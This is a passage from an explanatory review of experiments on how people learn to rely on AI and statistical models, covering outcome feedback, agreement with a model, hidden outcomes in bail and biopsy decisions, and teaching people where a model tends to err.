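| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only (203 people) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
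| Third, conversations only (203 people) | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments also had groups for whom the model was right half the time. Their fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, which helps explain the high percentages.

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, typically about 95%. With feedback, the model's record changed how often people followed it by 46 percentage points. Without feedback, people followed the model slightly more if it had always been wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

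Feedback also affected how people described the model. In the first experiment, they rated from one to seven how often it had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 when the model had always been right, 4.6 when it had been right half the time and 5.6 when it had always been wrong. Green and Chen's participants learned the outcomes of eight times as many cases but showed no such ability to judge their model.

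One reason is that the evidence was much stronger. Each of the chatbot's answers was either right or wrong, whereas no single outcome can prove a 30% estimate wrong. Suppose someone thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. After one wrong answer, she should consider the 10% rate nine times as likely as the 90% rate, and after four in a row, more than 6,000 times as likely. In the earlier example with defendants, even the most informative outcome changed the odds by a factor of less than two.

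The records also differed far more than they would between most real models. But feedback can affect reliance even when the records differ less. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people adopted the language model's last answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on two. That difference in accuracy is still much larger than the one between the bail program and its users.

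People learned less from the outcomes than they could have. In the first experiment, 61% adopted the answer of a model that had just been wrong four times out of four. A model guessing at random between two answers would be wrong all four times only one time in sixteen, so the best response was probably to choose the opposite answer. Few people seem to have concluded this, and many also failed to learn that reversed confidence scores should be read the opposite way.

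The effect also appeared without conversation. In the third experiment, some people saw only a one-line message that named an answer, with no argument. With feedback, they followed it 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. But when the adviser in the fourth experiment was another participant, a perfect record made little difference (51%, compared with 45% after a mixed record). Jones and colleagues suggest that these advisers gained less credit for being right because they didn't understand the subject and so often argued badly even for right answers.

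Feedback also had a drawback in the third experiment. The model's fifth answer was always wrong, so everyone who adopted it gave up a right answer. Feedback raised the share who did this from 38% to 67% when the model had a good record and lowered it from 48% to 21% when it had a bad one. On average across the two records, people accepted the wrong answer about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

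People who followed the previously accurate model on the fifth question had good reason to defer to it again. On the first four questions, they had seen it get every answer right while two of their own most confident answers were wrong. They could not have known from that feedback that the fifth question would be different.

### Reporting outcomes in groups

Defendants' behaviour is less definite than the answer to a physics question, but a court could group the outcomes before showing them to a judge. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges record their own risk estimates and later tell them how many of the defendants they had considered high risk reoffended.

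The same could be done for a model's scores. If 100 defendants each have a true risk of 30%, the share who break the terms of release will usually be between 21% and 39%. A judge who saw that range of results for a score of 30% would have little reason to answer 0% or 100% instead, and a result of 50% would be a clear sign that the score was too low.

None of these experiments tested such reports. Lin and colleagues expect that the reports could correct a judge's general tendency to overestimate risk, but that improving her ability to tell which defendants are riskier would be harder.

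## How do people judge a model when outcomes do not come back?

Reviewers of risk predictions rarely get feedback as complete as these experiments provided. A college waits years to learn whether an admitted applicant was a good choice and never learns how a rejected one would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a related problem called *verification bias*. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, so a diagnostic method's record among those patients can misrepresent its accuracy.

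A reviewer may therefore see no outcomes, see them too late, or see them only for an unrepresentative group. She will still form an opinion of the model, but she has to base it on something else.

### Agreement in place of outcomes

A reviewer can always observe how often the model agrees with her. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy. They used speed dates again, and first had 315 people predict the outcomes and rate their confidence, to learn which dates people felt sure about and what most people would predict.

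In the main experiment, 301 new participants judged twenty dates that people tend to feel sure about, then ten they tend to feel unsure about. For each date, they answered, saw a model's prediction and answered again, but they never learned the outcome. Each of three groups saw a different model's predictions for the first twenty dates. Every model was right on 14 of those dates, and so was the majority answer among people, but the models differed in how many of the majority's mistakes they shared.

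| Model's agreement with the majority | Mistakes shared with the majority | Model right when they agreed | Model right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| 70% | 3 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 100% | 6 | 14 of 20 | No disagreements |

For the last ten dates, all three models made identical predictions. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation. This was true whether the model was right or wrong. They also believed it was more accurate.

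People relied most on the model that gave the majority's answer on all of the first twenty dates. That model could help them least, because it could never correct anyone who made a common mistake. The model with 40% agreement made none of the majority's mistakes. When it agreed with the majority, both were right, and when it disagreed, there was an even chance that the majority was wrong and should reconsider.

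Lu and Yin then tested whether agreement still matters once people know the model's accuracy. They had 466 people judge the same thirty dates with a model that agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first twenty. Before the last ten, participants learned that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of the first twenty. The higher stated accuracy raised the switch fraction by about a third of a standard deviation, and agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect.

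A single accuracy figure may therefore be enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. But the two levels of agreement were only 30 percentage points apart, compared with 60 between the highest and lowest levels in the earlier experiment, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

When the model had been 80% accurate, people seemed to rely on it less if it had agreed with them more often, although this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. They had good reason to, because a model that is right on 16 of 20 dates makes only four mistakes. Someone who disagreed with it on ten dates must therefore have been wrong on at least six, while someone who disagreed on only four might have got all twenty right.

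Another experiment gave 402 people no feedback and varied how sure they felt about the dates on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on dates they felt sure about made people rely on the model less later, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the dates on which they agreed. If they had felt unsure about most of those dates, confident disagreement had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when they disagree with a model on one of the few answers they feel sure about.

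This result is less secure than the others. The four groups saw different dates and also differed in how often they actually agreed with the model. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin left out the quarter of participants who had agreed with the model most often.

### Advisers who repeat one's mistakes

The idea that people judge advice by whether it matches their confident answers comes from research on human advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call it the *agreement-in-confidence* heuristic. A person who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, but when she is unsure, she learns less about the adviser from a disagreement.

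Their participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which had more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so everyone was right about 70% of the time. A virtual adviser, shown with a photograph of a face, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and confidence. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others learned only their overall accuracy after each block.

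In the first experiment, 46 people met each of four advisers about a hundred times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their mistakes were independent of the participant's. The more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers and confidence, even among those who heard no feedback tone. Each group had only 23 people, too few to establish that feedback made no difference, but people clearly learned something without it. Far fewer encounters may not be enough. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback could not tell a good model from a bad one after four questions.

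Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with 46 new people, separated how accurate advisers were from how often they agreed with the participant. The table shows what two of the four advisers would do in ten typical trials, of which the participant gets seven right and three wrong.

| | Accurate adviser who often disagrees | Inaccurate adviser who often agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the participant's right answers | 5.5 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |
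| Agrees with the participant's wrong answers | 0.5 of 3 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement | 60% | 80% |

The two advisers differ only when the participant is wrong: one corrects most of her mistakes, while the other repeats them. People who heard no feedback tone rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accuracy still had some effect on how much an adviser influenced these people, but agreement had a larger effect. When people heard the tone, accuracy mattered more than agreement, although they still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

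A third experiment isolated the role of confidence by using three advisers with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often when the participant was right and confident, another when the participant was right but unsure, and the third equally often in both cases. Without feedback, the adviser who agreed more with confident answers influenced participants most. With feedback, participants rated this adviser as less competent than the one who agreed more with their unsure answers. The latter was more useful because people need support most when they are unsure.

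Without feedback, the neutral adviser got slightly lower ratings than the adviser who backed unsure answers, who should have come last under the heuristic. The difference could be due to chance.

### When agreement is a good guide

On yes-or-no questions, a simple formula connects agreement with accuracy. Let *a* be the share of cases the reviewer gets right, *b* the share the model gets right, and *j* the share that both get wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

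agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*j*

If their mistakes are independent, *j* is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the formula becomes the one Pescetelli and Yeung use:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The table applies this second formula to a weak model and a strong one.

| Reviewer's own accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate model | Agreement with a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
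| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 43% | 49% | 44% |

Higher agreement indicates a better model if the reviewer is usually right, but agreement is unrelated to the model's quality if the reviewer is guessing. The last row uses the unaided accuracy from the loan-approval pilot, and reviewers with that accuracy would agree less often with a better model.

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time needs about 180 cases to tell the 60% model from the 90% one by agreement alone, with a 5% risk of error either way. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time needs about 36. This is a reason to give more weight to confident answers, provided that people are more accurate when they feel confident. People felt sure about the twenty dates that Lu and Yin chose, but most of them were wrong on six.

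A reviewer who treats her own answers as the truth will also underestimate the accuracy of any model that does better than chance. If she is right 70% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time will seem to her to be right only 66% of the time.

Shared mistakes cause the opposite error. If a reviewer's and a model's accuracy stay the same, each extra percentage point of cases that both get wrong raises their agreement by two points. When each is right 70% of the time, they may agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, as in Lu and Yin's experiment. They are likely to make the same mistakes when both rely on the same misleading facts in a file.

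People don't seem to allow for the overlap between a model's information and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated an AI system's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight.

Agreement within an AI system can also mislead people. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues made the system equally accurate whether its verdict on the photographs agreed or conflicted with its verdict on the technical data. But people who saw matching verdicts followed the advice more and caught fewer of its errors.

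Like Yin and colleagues, Lu and Yin recommend that people first test themselves. Lu and Yin suggest doing this on past cases with known outcomes. Running the model on the same cases could also show which mistakes a reviewer shares with it.

### Agreement about reasons

When a model explains a prediction, people can compare both its answer and its reasons with their own. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects judgments of the model's accuracy. Sixty students reviewed forty photographs that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog". For some students 95% of the labels were right, and for others 70% were. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw highlights on the background or nondescript fur.

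The students then predicted whether the system would label each of fifty new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. By both measures, students who had seen the odd highlights thought the system less accurate than those who had seen none. Sensible highlights did not detectably raise the students' opinion of it.

The explanations affected these students' judgment of accuracy even though the students could see whether each label was right. A reviewer who can't check the predictions might be swayed more, but the experiment didn't test that or measure reliance.

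It's also debatable whether the students made a mistake. A system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well do worse on new photographs, so the students had reason to expect more errors on those than on the first forty. Their low percentage estimates are harder to defend if they were estimating accuracy on the photographs they had already seen. Nourani and colleagues point out that an odd explanation may accurately describe how a system works.

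### Outcomes hidden by the decision

A reviewer who sees some real outcomes may still misjudge the model, because her decisions determine which ones she sees. Suppose a model flags 100 defendants as likely to break the terms of release, and 40 of them would do so if released. The reviewer detains 80 and releases the 20 who look safest to her, and 2 of those 20 break the terms.

| Flagged defendants | Would break the terms | Would comply | Flags that are right |
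|---|---|---|---|
| Released (outcome visible) | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Detained (outcome hidden) | 38 | 42 | 47.5% |
| All | 40 | 60 | 40% |

She sees the model wrong in 18 cases out of 20 and may conclude that its warnings are almost worthless. The model looks this bad because she is good at choosing which flagged defendants to release. If she had released 20 flagged defendants at random, about eight would have broken the terms, and she would have had a fair estimate of the model's record.

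The same skill can make the model look more accurate than it is when it predicts that defendants will comply. Suppose it predicts this for another 100 defendants, 20 of whom would break the terms if released. She detains the 30 who worry her most, including 15 of those 20. Of the 70 she releases, 5 break the terms, so the model looks 93% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. Across both groups, it looks 74% accurate (67 of 90 visible cases) but is really 60% accurate (120 of 200).

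The model's warnings can also look more accurate than they are if she is bad at telling who is safe to release. If 12 of the 20 flagged defendants she releases break the terms, the warnings will seem to be right 60% of the time instead of 40%. And if she detains everyone the model flags, she will never see a false alarm, however many people she detains needlessly.

In medicine, a doctor sees the outcome only when she acts on a warning. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse a doctor who uses a machine's advice to decide whether to order biopsies. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She always makes the choice that seems best for the current patient, and updates her opinion of the machine only when a biopsy shows whether the patient has the disease.

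In this invented example, a machine may be either the better or the worse of two types. The better type detects 90% of diseased patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones. The worse type detects 70% and raises false alarms for 20%. A confirmed alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and a false alarm halves them. The table shows the typical results for 100 patients if the doctor always follows the machine's recommendation on whether to order a biopsy.

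| | Better machine, 10% of patients diseased | Worse machine, 50% of patients diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarms (visible) | 9 | 35 |
| False alarms (visible) | 9 | 10 |
| Missed cases (hidden) | 1 | 15 |
| Correct all-clears (hidden) | 81 | 40 |
| Odds that the machine is better, from visible results | Divided by 53 | Multiplied by 6.5 |
| Odds that the machine is better, from all results | Multiplied by 87 | Divided by about 20,000 |

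Suppose the machine is better than the doctor and the disease is rare. While she follows the machine, she doesn't biopsy the patients it clears, so she sees its false alarms but not its many correct all-clears. She loses faith in it and goes back to ordering biopsies on her own judgment. Some of those patients are ones the machine would have cleared, so she sees some of its all-clears tested and her opinion of it recovers. She then follows it again, and the cycle restarts. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, she never becomes sure whether the machine is better than she is.

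When the disease is common enough, the doctor can come to trust a worse machine permanently, because its confirmed alarms keep raising her opinion of it and she never learns about the patients it missed. An early run of false alarms may instead lead her to rely on her own judgment and discover that the machine is worse. In this example, she never makes up her mind about a better machine if fewer than about 23% of patients have the disease, and she can permanently trust a worse one if more than about 44% do.

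People can therefore keep overruling a machine without distrusting machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) emphasises. Missing outcomes can't explain the algorithm aversion in the forecasting experiments, where people saw the true answer every time, but they might explain some of it in hospitals. The result is mathematical, and real doctors could avoid the problem by using more evidence. In the rare-disease example, the worse machine would raise about 25 alarms per 100 patients and the better one 18, so a doctor could learn something by counting alarms.

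Hidden outcomes affect a model's developers as well as its users. According to *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, developers usually build pretrial models using only the outcomes of released defendants. If they also test a model only on released defendants, its stated accuracy may not apply to everyone who comes before a judge.

The same work used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes, and the corrected models predicted more accurately. Under this assignment, lenient and strict judges hear similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only lenient judges would release are evidence about the people strict judges detain. A judge can't make this correction from her own cases alone, but a court could make it by pooling the records of all its judges.

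## Do people learn which cases a model gets wrong, or only how good it is overall?

A reviewer who follows a model less after seeing its mistakes may have concluded that it is worse overall than she thought. She may instead have learned its *error boundary*, the line between the kinds of case it gets right and the kinds it gets wrong, which she needs to know to decide when to overrule it.

A hypothetical loan model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 55% of self-employed applicants. A reviewer sees equal numbers of both and at first follows 70% of the model's predictions in each group. The table shows what she might do after some experience with the model.

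| Share of predictions followed | Salaried | Self-employed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After learning only that the model is worse than she thought | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| After learning where it goes wrong | 80% | 30% | 55% |

Average reliance on a model falls by the same amount whether people learn which cases it gets wrong or only how good it is overall, so an experimenter has to measure reliance separately for the self-employed and for everyone else. Even if people rely on the model less for the self-employed, they may have doubted it about that group from the start rather than learned from its record. To rule this out, an experimenter can compare people's reliance before and after they see the record, or give different people models that do badly on different groups.

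Some experiments with feedback found no such gap. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people who learned every outcome but saw no confidence scores switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether or not it was likely to be right. In Green and Chen's study, people did not rely more on risk scores when the scores were more accurate. How to interpret these results depends on how much people could have learned from the outcomes they saw.

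### Two outcomes for each kind of case

Twenty outcomes give a rough estimate of a model's overall accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on twenty cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 percentage points. If those cases are split evenly among ten kinds, there are two of each kind, and the standard error for each kind rises to about 28 points.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on eight of the ten kinds of case and 50% of the time on the other two. After twenty cases, the reviewer will have seen at least one mistake on about three kinds, on average. About half of those will be kinds the model is good at, where the mistake was bad luck.

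If she somehow knew that two kinds in ten were weak, but not which, she could work out what each record was worth:

| Model's record on one kind of case | Chance that this kind is weak | Best estimate of accuracy on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | 7% | 87% |
| One right, one wrong | 41% | 74% |
| Two wrong | 86% | 56% |

She should therefore be slow to rely on the model more for some kinds of case than for others. If it gets one of two cases of a kind wrong, it is still more likely to be strong than weak on that kind. People who rely on the model equally for every kind of case after seeing twenty varied cases may be responding sensibly to limited evidence.

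With twenty outcomes for each kind, or 200 in all, she could call a kind weak whenever the model got six or more cases wrong, and she would misjudge only about 1% of strong kinds and 2% of weak ones. But few experiments last that long, and she would have to keep ten tallies in her head.

This calculation assumes that an outcome on one kind of case gives her no information about the others. If the model's mistakes follow a rule that covers many kinds of cases, she can learn much faster.

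### Small circles

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can find such a rule. In their game, Mechanical Turk workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects with help from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Workers received feedback after each decision.

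The researchers generated the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. The only way to earn a high score was to learn when Marvin was wrong. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and nothing else.

Under these payments, knowing only Marvin's overall accuracy could earn a worker nothing. Suppose Marvin is right about four objects in five. Over five typical objects, a worker who always accepts would gain 16 cents and lose 16 cents, and one who always computes would also end up with nothing. A worker who knows the rule for when Marvin is wrong would earn 16 cents by computing only in those cases.

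In principle, two mistakes can reveal a rule like this. Suppose each object is small or large, red or blue, and a circle or a square, and the worker knows that Marvin fails on some combination of two features. There are twelve such combinations. If Marvin errs on a small red circle, only three remain: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. If it then errs on a small blue circle, the rule must be that it fails on small circles. With five features instead of three, the first mistake would leave ten combinations, and with ten features it would leave 45.

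Bansal and colleagues traced how one worker found the rule in the three-feature version. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles only. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and later made a mistake on another small red circle. She seemed to realize only then that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before about the 45th object.

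On average, workers also got closer to the best possible earnings as they played. This is good evidence of case-level learning, because the researchers randomly gave workers different but equivalent rules for when Marvin failed. Marvin might fail on red squares for one worker and on blue circles for another, so workers could not have worked out where to override it from prior beliefs about machines.

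However, the researchers hired 25 workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who weren't trying. That would also have removed some who tried but failed to learn the rule, so the results overstate how well an ordinary group would do. They can still show which versions were harder.

Two versions with the same number of features could differ a lot in difficulty. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one. Scores also generally fell as objects had more visible features. For a given number of visible features, scores were higher when the rule for Marvin's errors combined more features. But a narrower rule may also leave more objects on which people can safely accept Marvin's answer, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that people learned the rule better.

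The researchers then made the boundary less reliable. The table gives the chance that Marvin is wrong on objects that fit the rule and on objects that don't, and the average amount a worker would earn by accepting Marvin's answer on an object that doesn't fit.

| Wrong when the object fits the rule | Wrong on other objects | Average earnings from accepting on other objects | Workers making the best choice |
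|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4¢ | Rose over time to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | 4¢ | Rose over time to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 4¢ | Rose over time to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1¢ | Stayed close to 50% |

The figures in the last column follow trend lines, so not every worker was right on every late object. People could learn the boundary when the model was occasionally right by luck inside it, but hardly learned it when the model made mistakes on both sides. Every mistake is reliable evidence of the rule when mistakes happen only inside the boundary, but if they can happen anywhere, a worker can't know whether a mistake on a large blue square is part of a pattern or noise.

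The last version also gave people less reason to learn. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost four times what accepting a right one earned, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. At 85%, accepting earned an average of one cent, so workers who computed every answer themselves gave up very little money. Some workers may have done so to be safe, not because they failed to see the pattern.

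Few researchers have followed up on these comparisons, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work compared different patterns of AI errors. In the diagram experiment, it made little difference whether a tool failed on easy or hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues suspect this is because both patterns were about equally noticeable. They propose that reliance depends partly on how clearly people perceive what a tool can do, whether or not its abilities resemble a person's. For example, people use a calculator without hesitation because they know exactly what it is for, even though it multiplies better than any human and can't hold a conversation. Anthis and colleagues call for experiments that vary how easy an error pattern is to learn.

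### Noisy photographs

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), participants could draw on both their own skill and an image classifier's confidence scores, unlike people in the assembly-line game. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and bicycle. The classifier highlighted the categories it scored as likely, with darker shades for higher confidence. Participants rated their own confidence as low, medium or high.

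Each person worked with one of three classifiers. Classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. Nobody was told this, but everyone saw the right answer after each photograph.

The 75 people in one experiment answered before and after seeing the classifier's advice. Another 60 saw the advice alongside the photograph. The researchers estimated what these 60 would have answered alone by having them judge some photographs without help and building a statistical model.

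The statistical model first estimates the chance *θ* that a particular person would get a particular photograph right alone, from the person's skill and the photograph's difficulty. If that unaided answer would differ from the classifier's, the person switches with probability *α*. When the classifier is right, this means

Pr(final answer is right) = *θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *α*

For example, suppose people would classify 50% of a set of photographs correctly on their own, and 80% with help from a classifier that is right on all of them. Then *α* is 0.6, because they adopted the classifier's answer in 60% of the cases where they would have been wrong. The full model estimates a separate *α* for each combination of three levels of personal confidence, four levels of classifier confidence and three classifiers.

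People followed the advice most when they were unsure and the classifier was confident. At similar levels of confidence, they also followed a more accurate classifier more often. Estimated switching among people who saw the advice immediately closely resembled actual switching among people who answered first. Accuracy was similar in both experiments, so asking people to answer first had no detectable benefit here, unlike in Green and Chen's study.

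The results for classifier A are the best evidence that people chose well when to follow a model's advice. Classifier A was less accurate than the participants were on their own, yet its advice made them more accurate. Adopting its answers at random would have made them less accurate, so they must have followed it mainly in cases where it was more likely to be right than they were.

The researchers also found that people's average strategies beat 97% of randomly generated ones with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. Random strategies are easy to beat because they include absurd ones, such as following advice only when the classifier is unsure. A few individuals did poorly even by this standard.

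It is less clear what people learned about their classifier. They had no information about its accuracy except what they saw, so those with classifier C must have learned that it was good. But people may have started the experiment already inclined to follow confident advice when unsure. Tejeda and colleagues' model estimates one strategy for the whole experiment and doesn't track how it developed. They also didn't test whether people noticed that a classifier was bad at a particular category, such as cats. People may have learned only the classifier's overall quality from the feedback, and used their own uncertainty and the shading to decide whether to follow it on each photograph.

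Tejeda and colleagues point to two advantages their participants had: people are experts at recognizing everyday objects, so they know when they are unsure, and the participants saw feedback after each of about 200 photographs.

### When the cases change

A reviewer who knows a model's error boundary can also cope better when her cases change. Suppose the loan reviewer moves from a branch where one applicant in ten is self-employed to one where half are. The model's accuracy within each group stays the same, but its overall accuracy falls:

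- old branch: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%
- new branch: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%

If she had learned only the overall figure, she would rely on the model too much at the new branch until she had seen enough mistakes to adjust. She could keep using it as before if she had learned the two rates separately.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but the link between a case's features and its outcome does not. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models when this happens. The shift can also bring in *out-of-distribution* cases, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that stated accuracy is a poor guide to these cases. The reviewer's own record is also a poor guide if it contains none of them.

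Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that the usual experiments limit what people can contribute by leaving out cases unfamiliar to the model. A model tends to do worse on such cases, which gives people more chance to improve on its predictions. Liu, Lai and Tan tested people on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. They also let people explore explanations of the model's predictions interactively, but found that this improved performance little and could reinforce people's biases.

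### Lessons about weak spots

If people need dozens of outcomes to discover which cases a model gets wrong, it might be quicker to teach them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) chose teaching examples by assuming that people handle a new case as they learned to handle the most similar example, and fall back on their earlier beliefs if no example seems similar enough. A good lesson must therefore also show people how widely each example applies.

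Participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and could press a button to let a simulated AI system answer instead. The passages covered 11 topics, such as football or music, and the system was either always right or always wrong on each topic. The boundary between the topics it got right and those it got wrong was as clear as Marvin's, but had more parts to remember.

Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the system's answer, two contrasting passages that showed the topic's boundaries, and the topic's most typical words. They then wrote down a lesson, which they could consult later. The test that followed had 15 questions and gave no feedback. People could hand a question over to the system, but couldn't see its answer first.

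Half of the 50 participants wrote the right lessons, of the form "the AI is good at this topic". Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of the topic. For example, one decided that the system was good at "people", when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

The system was right on seven test questions and wrong on eight. The reported averages imply roughly how many of each people handed over:

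| Group | Handed over when the system was right | Handed over when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, wrote the right lessons | 61% | 47% |
| Taught, wrote other lessons | 63% | 55% |
| Not taught, but saw the system's answer first | 61% | 39% |

Even people who had written down the right lessons, and had them on the screen, did not always follow them. Following them perfectly would have given 100% and 0% on the topics they covered. People who wrote the right lessons scored higher overall than other taught participants (62.8 against 53.5 on a 100-point scale of how well answers matched the correct ones). But the lessons may not have caused the difference, because careful people may both write better lessons and answer questions better.

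As a group, taught participants scored 58.2 and untaught participants 57.6. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the system's answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of teaching. A third group of 50 studied different examples, with important words highlighted but no contrasting passages, and only 14 of them wrote the right lessons. Using contrasting passages to show where each topic ended apparently helped people draw the right lessons, though many did not act on them.

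A developer can also describe a model's weak spots to users instead of teaching them by example. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose giving users "behavior descriptions", details of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Developers often discover such patterns while testing a system. For the loan model, a description might be "often wrong about self-employed applicants".

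In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of similar cases where people relied on an AI system wrongly. They had a language model describe each group, then taught people the descriptions before they started work. The lessons made people more accurate at a task with images, but not at answering exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5.

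Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, reused the exam questions and descriptions from that study to test whether people had learned anything that their accuracy did not show. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, then studied the descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

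There was no group that judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look. The results also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct judgments before the lesson | Correct judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where judgments got worse, people seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't clearly fit. The test had only a few questions per subject, so one misleading question could account for much of the decline. But the participant who thought the system was good at "people" made the same kind of mistake, and a game worker who overrode Marvin on every small object would be making it too.

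Even a perfect student can learn only the patterns that exist. Stringham and colleagues used two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

- **Coverage** = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors
- **Error ratio** = the model's errors in the group ÷ its right answers in the group

They applied these to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by skill, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The researchers excluded another skill with 0% accuracy, which would have been the easiest to teach. A person who learned to avoid GPT-4o on its one weak skill would still face almost 89% of its errors.

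Finding the patterns automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues rated how well generated descriptions matched the known weak skills and subjects, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simple method of showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. The 2023 algorithm never scored above 3.25, so some of the descriptions that people studied may have been misleading.

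Experiments have therefore shown that people can learn an error boundary from outcomes when it follows a simple rule, the model makes no mistakes outside it, and feedback continues for dozens of cases. A good model's remaining errors are likely to resemble those in the hardest version of Marvin's game, with some on both sides of any boundary a reviewer could draw. The reviewer would also see errors less often, so she would have fewer examples to learn a pattern from.

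## Why does better-placed reliance often fail to improve decisions?

People can follow a model in the right cases and still make no better decisions than before. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, confidence scores changed when people followed the model but made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final answers. Part of the explanation is how good people's own answers are in the cases where the model is weak.

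Suppose a model is right in 55% of its low-confidence cases and 95% of its high-confidence cases, with half of all cases in each group. Two people, E and F, are equally good at the high-confidence cases, but F is much better at the low-confidence ones.

| Who answers | Low-confidence cases right | High-confidence cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Person E alone | 52% | 80% | 66% |
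| Person E on low-confidence cases, model on the rest | 52% | 95% | 73.5% |
| Person F alone | 70% | 80% | 75% |
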